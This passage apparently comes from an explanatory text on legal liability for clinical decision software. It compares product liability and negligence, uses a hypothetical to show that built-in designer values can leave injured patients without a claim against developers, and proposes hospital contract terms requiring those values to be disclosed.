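| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, if the error makes the software defective and causes injury | Usually nobody, unless the built-in values make the software unsafe |
| Negligence | The doctor or developer who was careless | Usually the doctor, for not discussing the risks and alternatives |

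The right-hand column has a gap where designers build their own values into a recommendation. Suppose a patient who puts *x* at 40 has the operation because the software, designed only to minimise deaths, recommends it, and the patient survives with lasting harm. It would be hard to call the software defective, because its probabilities were correct and it worked as designed. The patient's best claim is probably against the surgeon, for not explaining that declining was a reasonable choice, and the designers might not be liable at all.

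A hospital can partly close this gap when it buys the software. The contract could require the developer to disclose every value built into a recommendation and to pay if it hides one. This would give the developer a reason to leave *x* open, though it wouldn't give the patient a claim against the developer.
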